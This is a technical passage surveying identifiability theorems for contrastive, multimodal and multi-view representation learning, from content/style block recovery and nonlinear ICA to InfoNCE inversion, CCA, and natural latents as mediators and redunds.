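It remains to show that h is invertible. The density of the outputs at any value is a sum over all the contents that map to that value. Each content contributes its own density divided by the factor by which h stretches volumes there. For a uniform output the sum is 1, so no contribution can exceed 1. This means h cannot flatten the content space anywhere, so it is one-to-one near every point. If there is a single content variable, h must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and therefore invertible.

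With two or more content variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on a lemma by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, and the argument has a gap like the one in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. The lemma's conclusion holds for closed surfaces such as a sphere, but it can fail for an open cube. For example, the integral of exp(t²) from 0 to z, as a map from the complex plane to itself, is one-to-one near every point and reaches every point, yet it sends some distant points to the same place. An open square can be stretched smoothly over the plane, and with a suitable stretching the final outputs are exactly uniform. An encoder built this way would achieve a loss of 0 while giving the same code to some widely separated values of the content. The theorem holds if contents near the edge of their range always map to the edge of the cube. Without that condition, the code still narrows the content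 down to a set of isolated possibilities.

The same proof gives a weaker result for Barlow Twins. The perfect encoder above also minimises the Barlow Twins loss, but uncorrelated outputs need not be uniform or even independent, so the loss may have other minimisers that do not recover the content.

### Too little variation, or the wrong number of outputs

If augmentation never changes a style variable, the encoder will treat that variable as content, even if the designer considers it irrelevant. Augmenting both images in a pair makes style variables differ more often. If each augmentation has a 50% chance of altering a given variable, an original and an augmented image differ in it half the time, but two independently augmented images differ in it 75% of the time.

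The maximum-entropy theorem also assumes that the encoder has exactly n_c outputs. With fewer outputs, many different encoders are optimal, and none captures all the content. Suppose that height and width are both content but the encoder has only one output. An encoder that outputs the percentile of height has a loss of 0, and so does one that outputs the percentile of width or of height plus width. Training may settle on any of these.

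An encoder with more outputs than content variables will also encode style. Suppose that height is the only content and the encoder has two outputs. If both were smooth functions of height, the output pairs would lie on a curve inside the unit square. A curve has no area, so the differential entropy of the outputs would be minus infinity and the loss would be infinite. Every encoder with a finite loss must therefore use some style to fill the extra dimension. For example, an encoder that outputs the percentiles of height and brightness has a loss of only 1/6, even if the augmentation redraws the brightness from scratch.

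In practice nobody knows n_c, and it changes whenever the augmentations change. A practitioner can increase the number of outputs until performance stops improving much, but the theorem does not cover this heuristic.

The model may also fit real augmentations poorly. The theorem assumes that f can produce the augmented image from some setting of the latents. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that colour distortion creates colour combinations that no setting of the individual hue variables in their rendered scenes could produce. The distortion therefore introduces additional factors, and if some of these are constant within a pair, an encoder can use them instead of the intended content.

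### Pictures and captions

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the model of content and style to a picture and its caption, giving each its own mixing function and private factors. The picture is f₁(c, s, m₁) and the caption is f₂(c, s̃, m₂), where s̃ is again an altered copy of s. The private factors m₁ and m₂ are independent of each other and of c, s and s̃.

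Their rendered scenes illustrate the four parts. The caption states an object's shape and rough position, which are content. Colour is style because the caption uses the nearest colour name from a palette chosen at random from three, so the hue in the picture does not determine the word. Lighting and background colour affect only the picture, and phrasing affects only the caption.

Each modality has its own encoder with n_c outputs, and training minimises

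E‖ g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂) ‖ − ½[ H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂)) ].

The theorem states that both encoders then block-identify the content. The argument that removes the private factors is the same as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, who had already allowed different mixing functions for the two views. The local argument removes style as before. The present theorem is new in allowing the views to share a factor imperfectly, allowing this factor to depend on the content, and not requiring the encoders to be invertible.

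The assumptions are less plausible for captions than for augmented images. Since f₂ must be invertible, the caption has to determine the content exactly. A caption that calls a mug "tall" does not determine its height in millimetres, so the most that pair can share about height is the category "tall". The theorem does not cover categories because it assumes all latents are continuous. This limitation showed up in the experiments of Daunhawer and colleagues, where encoders kept some information about the caption's phrasing, a private but discrete factor. Occlusion and labelling mistakes can also break the exact match in some pairs.

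Colour causes a different problem because the two modalities share it without matching exactly. A contrastive encoder will encode colour if it has more output dimensions than the exactly matching content needs. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning can encode any shared factor, whether or not the match is exact. Reducing the number of output dimensions restricts the encoder to content that matches exactly.

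### Views that each show a part

With more than two views, one uninformative view can remove a factor from the part that all of them share. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this loss by recovering a separate block of shared latents for each subset of views. Its motivating example is medical testing, where an X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI may show damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection, so each view depends on only some of the latents.

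Here the "content" of a subset of views means the latents that affect every view in that subset. Each view's code must match the codes from the others in the subset, so it cannot depend on a latent that does not affect all of them. If the code has enough entropy and the right number of outputs, it recovers all of the content. The latents may depend on one another, but each view's mixing function must be invertible on the latents that affect that view.

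Their running example has six latents and four views, each missing one latent.

| Views compared | Latents in the shared block |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| All four | 1, 2 |

Four views have eleven subsets with at least two members, and the number roughly doubles with each further view. Yao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that uses one encoder per view instead of separate encoders for every subset. Binary switches select the outputs that belong to each subset's block, and the method chooses the solution with the most outputs switched on among those that minimise the loss. This removes the need to know the size of any shared block, though one must still know how many latents affect each view. Finding the right switches is a hard optimisation problem, and they suggest treating the block sizes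 as settings to tune.

The intersection of two recovered blocks is always recoverable. According to Yao and colleagues, the difference between two blocks is also recoverable if it is independent of their intersection. In the example, removing latents 1 and 2 from the block for views 1, 2 and 3 isolates latent 3, provided latent 3 is independent of the other two. If all six latents are independent, the same method isolates latents 4, 5 and 6. Latents 1 and 2 cannot be separated from each other because every view contains both.

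The rule for differences holds when the difference is a single latent, as it is here. If the difference contains two or more latents, the rotation that is a counterexample to the second theorem of Lyu and colleagues is also a counterexample to this rule, with an angle that depends on the intersection.

*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) weakens the assumptions further, since its mixing functions only have to be one-to-one. It gives conditions for recovering individual variables as well as blocks, including variables that belong to a single modality.

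The usual way to extend contrastive learning to three or more modalities is to add up a similarity score for every pair. In *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Stuart and Wolf (2026) prove that such a model can match the distribution of any modality given any one other, but cannot represent every joint distribution. For example, suppose two modalities are independent fair bits and a third records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so pairwise scores capture no relationship, even though any two determine the third. This limit does not affect the recovery of exactly shared content, which the example lacks, because such content is visible in every pair.

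### Reading a block and editing it

Block-identifiability leaves the coordinates inside a block arbitrary, which could matter to anyone who edits a representation to change one concept. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask which changes of representation preserve the meaning of such edits. They treat the learned coordinates as variables in a detailed causal model and human concepts as variables in a simpler one. Each concept is a function of one block. Setting a whole block to fixed values must have the same effect on the concepts as setting the corresponding concept in the simpler model.

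They prove that a change of representation preserves every correspondence of this kind if and only if it transforms each block invertibly on its own and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. A transformation that mixes blocks may preserve some correspondences, but it always breaks at least one. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are one-bit blocks, and the new representation stores y₁, which records whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and y₂ = x₂. Reading the first concept now requires both coordinates, and setting x₁ to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁ to a fixed value.

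An edit can therefore reliably target a whole block, but not a single coordinate within it. Suppose one model stores a mug's height and width as (h, w) and another stores them as (h + w, w). Setting the height to 10 cm means setting the first coordinate to 10 cm in the first model, but to 10 cm plus the current width in the second. A natural latent is also determined only as a block, so its individual coordinates aren't reliable targets for editing either.

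The guarantee needs every block to be identified, but the content theorems identify only one. For example, the encoder that outputs h and b + h satisfies the invertible-encoder theorem. Raising its first output by 10 while holding the second fixed lowers b by 10, which gives a taller mug in dimmer light. The maximum-entropy theorem does not help, because its encoder has no separate style block to hold fixed. So these theorems support reading the content from a representation, but they do not guarantee that one can edit the content without changing the style.

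Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment on artificial data with two concepts, each stored in a two-dimensional block alongside an irrelevant factor. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They changed a concept by editing its block in the reference model, and used fitted linear maps with an offset to transfer the edit to the other models. The normalised squared error relative to the true generator's output was about 0.007 in the reference model and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the others. The test was favourable because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the generator and the researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts. The theorem likewise takes the blocks and their link to the concepts as given.

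Recovering shared content also leaves open any question that depends on how the unshared parts are related. Thapa and Hernández (2026) study this for databases in *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining*. Suppose a billing system lists customers by email address and records overdue invoices, while a support system lists them by an internal code and records serious complaints. The question is whether any customer has both an overdue invoice and a serious complaint. If nothing links email addresses to codes, the records can be consistent with two pairings, one that makes the answer yes and another that makes it no. Any method that uses only this evidence must respond identically in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong with probability one half or more. More records or a larger model would not help, but a table linking addresses to codes would make the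 question answerable.

### Who decides what counts as content

Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines content and style, and they advise particular care in safety-critical domains such as medical imaging. If colour distinguishes diseased tissue from healthy tissue, an encoder trained with colour distortion will discard the information needed for diagnosis, as the theorem predicts. Image-level changes can also affect several latents at once in ways the designer did not intend. In their experiments, for instance, object class could be read reliably only when they combined crops with colour distortion.

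This weakens the case that such encoders discover structure in the world, since the augmentations reflect the designer's knowledge of what matters. One reply is that text and speech, video and sound, or successive moments in time all supply paired views without anyone deciding which changes are irrelevant. On this account, researchers use augmentation for still images because a single image has no second modality or later frame.

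Using video frames as views still requires choosing the interval between them, which acts much like an augmentation. Frames a second apart usually share the mug's position, while frames a day apart may not. Very little stays exactly constant between frames, but Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that regularities other than exact copying can also identify a block of latents. For example, a variable may have the same distribution in two environments, or its dependence on the previous moment may stay the same over time. The paper derives 30 earlier identification results as special cases. The regularity need not be causal, but it must fail for any code that responds to the remaining latents. Otherwise the method cannot separate the block from those latents, just as it cannot distinguish a style variable that never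 changes from content.

Views that nobody designed can also share unwanted factors. In *DISCERN*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a study of Alzheimer's disease that combines brain scans with memory tests. Both views vary with age, even in healthy people. If the study enrols older patients and younger healthy volunteers, age also predicts the diagnosis. But that link comes largely from how the study recruited people, and it may not hold at a hospital that recruits differently.

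A simplified calculation by Zhu and colleagues shows how badly this can fail. In it, a background factor matches the disease state in 90% of the people in one study and 10% of those in another. A rule that diagnoses from the background factor alone is wrong 10% of the time in the first study and 90% of the time in the second. If one knows how the disease and the background factor affect a physiological measurement, one can instead subtract the background factor's effect from the measurement and diagnose from the result, which is wrong about 2.3% of the time in each study.

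Recovering the latents does not solve this problem. In a simulation where the true latents were available, Zhu and colleagues reversed the enrolment pattern between training and testing. They scored models by the probability of ranking a diseased case above a healthy one, where chance is 0.5. An uncorrected model scored 0.043 in one setting and 0.265 in another, so in the first it nearly always ranked the healthy case higher. Removing the part of the evidence that varied with enrolment across several training studies raised the scores to 0.883 and 0.825.

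## The view that contrastive learning recovers all the latents when its loss fits the data

The content theorems recover only the latents that stay exactly the same between two views, and many natural pairs have none. Between two frames of a video, for example, the mug may turn slightly, the camera may drift and the light may change. Another family of theorems recovers all of the latents from such pairs, but requires stronger assumptions about how the latents vary from one view to the next.

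These theorems rely on a fact about classifiers. Suppose a classifier sees pairs (x, u), half of them genuine and half shuffled so that u comes from a different example. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its best estimate of the log-odds that a pair is genuine is

log p(x, u) − log p(x)p(u) = log p(x | u) − log p(x).

This log density ratio measures how much more likely x is given u than in general. If x = f(z) for a smooth, invertible f, then converting densities over images into densities over latents multiplies p(x | u) and p(x) by the same factor, which cancels. The log ratio therefore equals log p(z | u) − log p(z), which does not involve f. In each theorem, an assumption about the form of this function determines which encoders are compatible with it.

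### Latents that change over time

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, apply this idea by cutting a recording into segments and training a network to classify each moment by the segment it comes from. A linear classifier takes the network's last hidden layer as input. The latents, which they call sources, are independent of one another, and the distribution of each changes between segments in one respect, such as its variance.

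As a simplified example, suppose that two people talk at once, and that each voice is a Gaussian signal sᵢ whose variance σᵢ² depends on the segment. The log density ratio between segment t and segment 1 is then

−½ [ a₁(t) s₁² + a₂(t) s₂² ] + constant, with aᵢ(t) = 1/σᵢ²(t) − 1/σᵢ²(1).

The classifier can only take weighted sums of the hidden features, so the features must supply s₁² and s₂². If there are three segments and the two voices change differently across them, both squares are linear functions of two hidden features. If a₁ and a₂ always change in proportion, only one weighted sum of the squares appears, and the features need not separate the voices.

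Linear ICA can then separate the squared sources, because the squares of Gaussian signals are not Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs of the sources can also be recovered, but warn that the method in their proof may be very hard to implement.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replace the segment with any observed auxiliary variable u. It might be the past of a time series, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. They assume that the n latents are independent of one another given u:

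log p(z | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u).

The classifier's log-odds must have the matching form Σᵢ ψᵢ(gᵢ(x), u), where the encoder g is invertible and the functions ψᵢ are free. At the optimum, each output gᵢ(x) is an invertible function of a single latent. The latents are therefore recovered up to an element-wise map, which is much more specific than recovering them as a block.

The proof differentiates the log-odds with respect to two different encoder outputs. The classifier's side becomes zero, since each of its terms contains only one output. Subtracting the same equation at a reference value of u removes the log p(z) term from the other side. This leaves a linear equation with 2n unknowns, two for each latent: the product of its derivatives with respect to the two outputs, and its mixed second derivative. If u changes the distributions in enough different ways, 2n further values of u give 2n independent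 equations, so all the unknowns are zero and no latent can depend on two outputs at once.

Hyvärinen and colleagues call this requirement the assumption of variability, and say it is the only one of their assumptions that is neither weak nor natural. It fails if u changes only one parameter of each latent's distribution, as in the example of the two voices. This leaves an unknown linear mixture, which linear ICA has to undo.

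### Two noisy views of the same sources

The auxiliary variable can also be a second view. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* suggests this, and *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) states it explicitly. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the case where two instruments record the same independent sources, each through its own invertible mixing function. Noise corrupts each source separately before mixing.

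A classifier that tells matching recordings from mismatched ones recovers each source up to an invertible function if one view is free of noise. If both views are noisy, it recovers each view's corrupted version of the sources, with corresponding components across the two views. Each view's estimate approaches the true sources as that view's noise shrinks to zero. Gresele and colleagues also give conditions under which infinitely many views with additive noise determine each source up to scale and shift.

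Noise is essential here for identifying individual sources. If both views contained exactly the same sources, one could apply the rotated-Gaussian map to the sources and undo it inside both mixing functions. The new sources would be independent, exactly shared and compatible with all the data, so the shared sources could be identified only as a block. With noise, the same map is detectable because it would mix the noise of different sources. The sources can then be identified one by one, but the noise must still differ enough across their values, a condition that Gresele and colleagues call sufficiently distinct views.

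### Latents on a sphere

These earlier methods use specially structured classifiers. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, study ordinary InfoNCE. They assume that the latent z is a point on the unit sphere in N dimensions, with every point equally likely. For N = 3, z could be the direction from which light falls on a mug. The latent z̃ of the second photograph follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution around z, which is roughly a Gaussian confined to the sphere:

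p(z̃ | z) = exp(κ z·z̃) / C.

κ controls how close the two latents tend to be. With κ = 10 and N = 3, the two light directions are within about 21 degrees of each other in half of the pairs. Any direction can follow any other, so the views have no common part beyond a constant. Karakasis and Saad describe this as usual for distributions of practical interest.

The encoder g outputs an N-dimensional vector of fixed length r. Let h(z) = g(f(z)) be the map from true latents to learned ones. By the theorem, h is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) multiplied by r, given a smooth encoder and unlimited data and negatives. The proof has four steps.

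1. As the number of negatives M grows, L − log M approaches the average of −log [ exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / E′ exp(h(z)·h(z′)/τ) ], where z′ is the latent of an unrelated image. Since z′ is uniform, the average in the denominator is proportional to an integral over the sphere. Up to a constant factor, the fraction is then a probability density for z̃ given z, namely q(z̃ | z) = exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / C_h(z). The loss is therefore the cross-entropy between p and q, plus a constant.

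2. Cross-entropy is lowest exactly when q equals p. If r² = τκ, an encoder that inverts f and multiplies the result by r achieves this. Every minimiser must then satisfy h(z)·h(z̃)/τ − log C_h(z) = κ z·z̃ − log C.

3. Set z̃ = z. The first term on each side becomes κ, so the normalising constants are equal. Hence h(z)·h(z̃) = r² z·z̃ for every pair, which means that h preserves inner products up to a fixed factor.

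4. Choose N perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, e_N. By the third step, the vectors h(eᵢ)/r are also perpendicular and of unit length, so they can serve as axes for the outputs. The coordinate of h(z)/r along the i-th of these axes is z·eᵢ, which is the i-th coordinate of z itself. So h only rotates or reflects the latents and rescales them.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove the last step with derivatives, but the argument from perpendicular vectors does not need them.

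Uniformity matters because InfoNCE learns a density ratio. The best similarity is log p(z̃ | z) − log p(z̃), plus any function of z alone. It reduces to κ z·z̃ only if p(z̃) is constant. An encoder with outputs of length 1 also needs the temperature τ to equal 1/κ. The third step compares every z with every z̃, so the argument can fail if the pairs are less diverse than the model assumes.

At this optimum, the codes of two photographs differ exactly as much as their latents do. The codes are therefore not invariant to any change in the latents, although people often describe contrastive training as making representations invariant. With κ = 10, N = 3 and τ = 0.1, matching codes have an average inner product of 0.9. The alignment term is −9 and the spread term is about +7.0, for a total of about −2.0, compared with 0 for a collapsed encoder.

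A closely related loss discards style in the content theorems, where some latents match exactly across views and the encoder has just enough outputs to represent those latents. Here, every latent varies a little between views, and the encoder has enough outputs to represent them all.

### Latents in a box

Few quantities naturally lie on a sphere. A mug's position on a shelf, for instance, has a lower and an upper limit. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the latents are uniform over a convex body such as a box. Given the first latent z, the second latent z̃ has density proportional to exp(−δ(z, z̃)), where δ is a distance or an increasing function of one. The loss uses −δ(g(x), g(x̃))/τ as its similarity.

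The steps are nearly the same. At the optimum, q equals p, and setting z̃ = z makes both distances zero, so the normalising constants agree. The map h therefore preserves distances up to a fixed factor. By Piotr Mankiewicz's 1972 theorem, a distance-preserving map from one convex body onto another must be affine, so the encoder recovers the latents up to an affine map.

For some choices of the distance δ, the encoder recovers the individual latents. Suppose δ is the sum of the absolute changes in two latents, so that the pairs follow a Laplace distribution. A step of (1, 0) has length 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length of about 1.41. With ordinary straight-line distance, both steps have length 1. Zimmermann and colleagues consider distances that add up a fixed power of the changes, and of these, only straight-line distance is preserved by every rotation.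 With any of the others, the encoder recovers the separate latents up to order, sign and scale.

### Why the similarity must match the pairs

The proofs assume that some encoder can make q equal to p, which may be impossible if the similarity has the wrong form. Suppose a mug slides along a shelf from z to z̃, and the density of its second position falls off as exp(−|z − z̃|), but the loss uses squared distance. To fit the data, the squared distance between two codes must equal the distance between the positions. The codes for positions 0 and 1 must then be 1 apart, as must those for 1 and 2, while those for 0 and 2 must be √2 apart.

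An encoder with one output cannot do this, but an encoder with two can, by placing the codes at the corners of a right-angled triangle. Each further evenly spaced position requires another output. So a network with spare outputs could fit the pairs better by mapping positions on the shelf to points along a curve. A linear readout might still recover the position, but the code would no longer be an affine function of it.

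A similarity function can also be too flexible. If training could learn any similarity function, then for every invertible encoder there would be one that undoes the encoder's distortions and fits the data perfectly, so the optimum would identify the latents only up to an invertible function. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner allow a free function for each component and recover the components up to element-wise maps. Zimmermann and colleagues fix the whole similarity function and recover the latents up to the symmetries of the chosen distance.

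### Tests with the wrong distribution

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much a mismatch matters by passing ten artificial latents through a random invertible network and training encoders on the resulting pairs. They measured recovery by R², the share of the variation in the true latents that a linear function of the representation can explain. R² was 99.4% when all the assumptions held, compared with 99.7% for a network trained on the true latents and 67% for the raw observations. It was at least 98% in each of eleven settings that broke an assumption.

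Recovery of individual latents was less robust. The average correlation between each latent and its matching output was above 98% when the assumptions held. It fell to between 44% and 60% when the outputs were unbounded and either the true or the assumed distribution of the pairs was Gaussian. This fits the theory, since a Gaussian looks the same after a rotation. Confining the outputs to a box restored the correlation even with Gaussian pairs, probably because a box has preferred axes.

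A non-uniform distribution over the latents lowered R² only slightly until it became more concentrated than the distribution within pairs, and then R² dropped sharply. Matching images are then no more alike than unrelated ones, so the classifier has little to learn from.

They also rendered 250,000 images of a three-dimensional object, varying its position, rotation and colour, the colour of the ground, and the position and colour of a spotlight. These ten latents were uniformly distributed over a box.

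| How the second image differs | Similarity in the loss | R² | Single-latent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian steps | Squared distance, outputs in a box | 97% | 98% |
| Laplace steps | Squared distance, outputs in a box | 97% | 98% |
| Gaussian steps | Squared distance, unbounded outputs | 96% | 55% |
| Gaussian steps | Inner product on a sphere | 66% | 42% |
| Standard image augmentations | Inner product on a sphere | 46% | 46% |

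The inner product on a sphere, the usual choice in practice, did much worse here than a similarity suited to the box. R² was lowest with standard augmentations, which Zimmermann and colleagues attribute to a greater mismatch between the assumed and actual distributions of pairs. The content theorems suggest a more specific explanation, which is that colour distortion and cropping can change some latents almost completely, so encoding them does little to lower the loss. This is a reason not to use Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem to explain ordinary training on augmented images, even if it describes other kinds of pairs well.

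Results on natural video gave some support for choosing the similarity to suit the pairs. The pairs were outlines of pedestrians from nearby frames. Most latents barely change between such frames while a few change a lot, which a Laplace distribution describes better than a Gaussian. The single-latent correlation was between 74% and 81% with a Laplace similarity and between 58% and 68% with a Gaussian one.

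### Correlation and class labels

Canonical correlation analysis can achieve a comparable result without a chosen similarity function. In *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, Han, Matthes and Shen (2026) consider two views whose latents are jointly Gaussian, with every direction correlated across the views but none perfectly. If each encoder has as many outputs as there are latents, every optimal pair of encoders recovers each view's latents up to an affine map. This holds for the same reason as their multi-view theorem, and under the same condition on the weakest and strongest correlations.

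The result requires whitening, because an encoder could otherwise increase its covariance with the other view without limit by scaling up its outputs. Han and colleagues extend the theorem to several other distribution families, including gamma and Poisson, that allow a similar expansion in polynomials. They also prove that the finite-sample solution approaches the ideal one as the sample grows, provided training comes close enough to the best value of the objective.

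In tests on ten artificial latents, deep CCA and another method that whitens its outputs reached an R² of at least 98% for all five families of distributions. Barlow Twins, which only encourages uncorrelated outputs, reached 79% with Gaussian latents and about 25% in the worst case. On rendered images, deep CCA reached 98% and Barlow Twins about 86%. The theorem replaces the assumption about similarity with one about the latents themselves, so it still requires a particular form of distribution.

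The argument about time segments also carries over to ordinary supervised classification. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2025) assigns each class a point on the sphere and assumes that the latents of its images follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around that point. The log density ratio between any two classes is then linear in the latents. A standard classifier's log-odds are linear in its representation, so with enough well-spread classes the representation recovers the latents up to a linear map. A follow-up, *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026), allows any distribution over the latents but assumes directly that the log-odds of the labels are linear in them. It proves that if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are latent directions that affect the labels, the part the classifier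 uses is linear in the latents. With fewer dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. Further assumptions, such as non-negative activations kept as small as possible or latents that are mostly zero, make it possible to recover individual latents.

### How much rests on the assumed form

The main objection to these theorems is that their precision depends on an assumed form of distribution. A model of a mug's photographs could use the distance to the camera, d, or its logarithm, and both would describe the images equally well. But d and log d cannot both change by Gaussian steps between photographs. A loss based on squared distance favours whichever one does, so a different way of sampling pairs could change which description it favours, even with the same mug and camera.

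This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read out a particular quantity linearly. It matters less for anyone who only needs the representation to contain the information, since d and log d determine each other. Natural latents are also defined only up to such relabelling.

Zimmermann and colleagues reply that their experiments still recovered the latents up to an affine map under severe mismatches, and that such recovery is often enough for later tasks. However, the artificial mismatches were mostly in the shape and width of the distribution, and all latents changed by the same typical amount in each of those tests. Augmentations may leave one latent unchanged and redraw another, and R² was lowest with augmentations. A later loss, AnInfoNCE, addresses part of this problem by allowing different latents to vary by different amounts.

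They also reply that the theory makes a hidden assumption explicit, so practitioners who know how their pairs vary can choose a better loss. The video experiment supports this. The assumption is also partly testable, because the gap between the InfoNCE loss and its lowest possible value measures how badly q fits the data. That lowest value is usually unknown, but one can compare two similarities on the same pairs. A low loss still doesn't prove that the form is right, because extra outputs can compensate for the wrong similarity, as the shelf example shows.

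The assumption of uniform latents is harder to defend, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave open what should replace it. Reizinger and colleagues object that real data probably form clusters, so they build their model around class vectors. They also point out that practitioners usually discard the last few layers of a contrastive encoder after training, because the earlier layers work better on other tasks. The InfoNCE theorem describes the output of the discarded layers, while their own theorem applies to the representation just before the classification layer, which practitioners keep.

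## The view that any good predictor must carry the natural latent

Most of the theorems so far assume something about how latents produce the views, such as a smooth mixing function or a particular distribution of pairs. Wentworth and Lorell start instead from what a system must keep to predict one view from another. Their conclusion is looser than an identifiability theorem for a particular loss. They expect many kinds of systems to represent any natural latents that exist, whatever else those systems represent.

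Wentworth and Lorell take up a problem that goes back to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal structures, as models A and B of the mug photographs do. Yet babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies must have narrowed down the candidate meanings almost completely before they hear the word. They look for a property of a latent that would guarantee that different minds arrive at the same candidates.

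### Narrow channels and unreliable inputs

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so Wentworth and Lorell expect a system to represent it if the system predicts some observations from others and has limited bandwidth at some point between them.

Suppose one device observes X₁ and sends a message M to a second device, which predicts X₂. If M keeps everything in X₁ that helps predict X₂, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. M is therefore a mediator and determines the natural latent Λ, so its entropy is at least H(Λ). If its entropy equals H(Λ), M must be Λ itself, perhaps relabelled. For example, if X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C), a one-bit message that keeps everything useful must be A.

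A channel narrower than H(Λ) can carry only part of Λ, and the argument does not determine which part. All the information that X₁ holds about X₂ is information about Λ, so I(M; X₂) = I(M; Λ), and each bit of information about Λ reduces uncertainty about X₂ by one bit. Suppose the natural latent of two photographs consists of a mug's height, which has 16 equally likely values, and its glaze pattern, which has 1,024 equally likely variants and is independent of the height. A four-bit message can give the height exactly or narrow the pattern to 64 variants, and either one reduces uncertainty about the second photograph by four bits.

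Their other argument is that a natural latent is also the largest redund, so systems whose reasoning must be robust to individual inputs should tend to track it. For example, a robot may have two cameras, either of which can fail. Any quantity that the robot can compute identically from either camera is a function of Λ, so if the robot keeps as much of this information as possible, it keeps Λ.

Robustness usually requires less than this, though. The robot could estimate a room's brightness by averaging both cameras, and rely on one when the other fails. Its estimate would shift slightly, so it is not a redund, but the robot would still function. Wentworth and Lorell present both arguments as intuitions about what systems will often do, and say that convergence was not the main focus of their paper.

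### What one agent can guarantee about another

Their theorem on translatability assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Without that guarantee, translation can still succeed, depending on which latent Bob happens to use. Take X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C) again, and suppose Alice uses (A, B). Bob can compute her latent if he uses all three bits, but not if he uses (A, C), which contains nothing about B. If Alice uses A alone, Bob can compute it in both cases. Alice might still be unable to compute Bob's latent, since it may contain bits that hers lacks. Translation works in both directions if both latents are natural.

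Alice and Bob can disagree about everything except the distribution of these two variables. Wentworth and Lorell therefore see a use for the theorem in science, where, for example, general relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world using a latent that is natural over them, then the latents of any later theory must determine the old latent, provided they explain all the interactions between those parts. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that people could communicate by attaching words to natural latents, although those people would still have to work out which word refers to which latent.

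Both assumptions about Bob are hard to satisfy. Real agents may agree only approximately on the distribution, a weakness that Wentworth and Lorell discuss in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Bob's latent must also be a mediator, but no part of a trained network is labeled as its latent, so applying the theorem to a network means finding a part that mediates.

### From prediction to mediation

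Wentworth and Lorell do not connect their theorem to a training method, but one can derive a connection from standard facts about prediction. Let g(X₁) be a representation of the first view that keeps everything in X₁ that helps predict X₂:

P(X₂ | X₁) = P(X₂ | g(X₁)).

Given g(X₁), the rest of X₁ makes no difference to the distribution of X₂, so the two views are independent given g(X₁). This makes g(X₁) a mediator, and it therefore determines every redund, including any natural latent.

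Statisticians call such a representation a sufficient statistic. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, measure how far an encoder falls short of sufficiency by the information it loses about the other view, I(X₁; X₂) − I(g(X₁); X₂). This equals I(X₁; X₂ | g(X₁)), which is the mediation error of g(X₁). If Λ is an exact natural latent with finite entropy, the information about X₂ in either X₁ or g(X₁) is just information about Λ, so

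H(Λ | g(X₁)) = I(X₁; X₂) − I(g(X₁); X₂).

A representation that loses 0.1 bits of predictive information is therefore missing exactly 0.1 bits of the natural latent.

Lin and Mei's theorem about later tasks has a similar structure, although they do not discuss natural latents. They consider an encoder trained on augmented images and a target that someone later wants to predict, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Some function of the representation predicts the target with a mean squared error of at most a constant times

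B² √(information loss) + ε,

where B limits the size of the target and ε is the mean squared change that augmentation makes to it. If ε is zero, the target is a redund, because either augmented image gives the same value. If the information loss is also zero, the representation is a mediator and the prediction error is zero. In this special case, their theorem is another proof that a mediator determines a redund.

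In this argument, a "good predictor" has to predict the whole distribution of X₂. A network can predict the average without carrying the natural latent, as in the earlier example of vowels with random signs. X₁ must also influence the prediction only through the representation. If some connections bypass a layer, the predictor can be perfect even though that layer is missing part of Λ.

### Why the InfoNCE optimum is a mediator

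Contrastive training requires a model only to identify the true partner among several candidates, not to predict the distribution of X₂. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible similarity function, this is enough to make the representation a mediator. The derivation has four steps.

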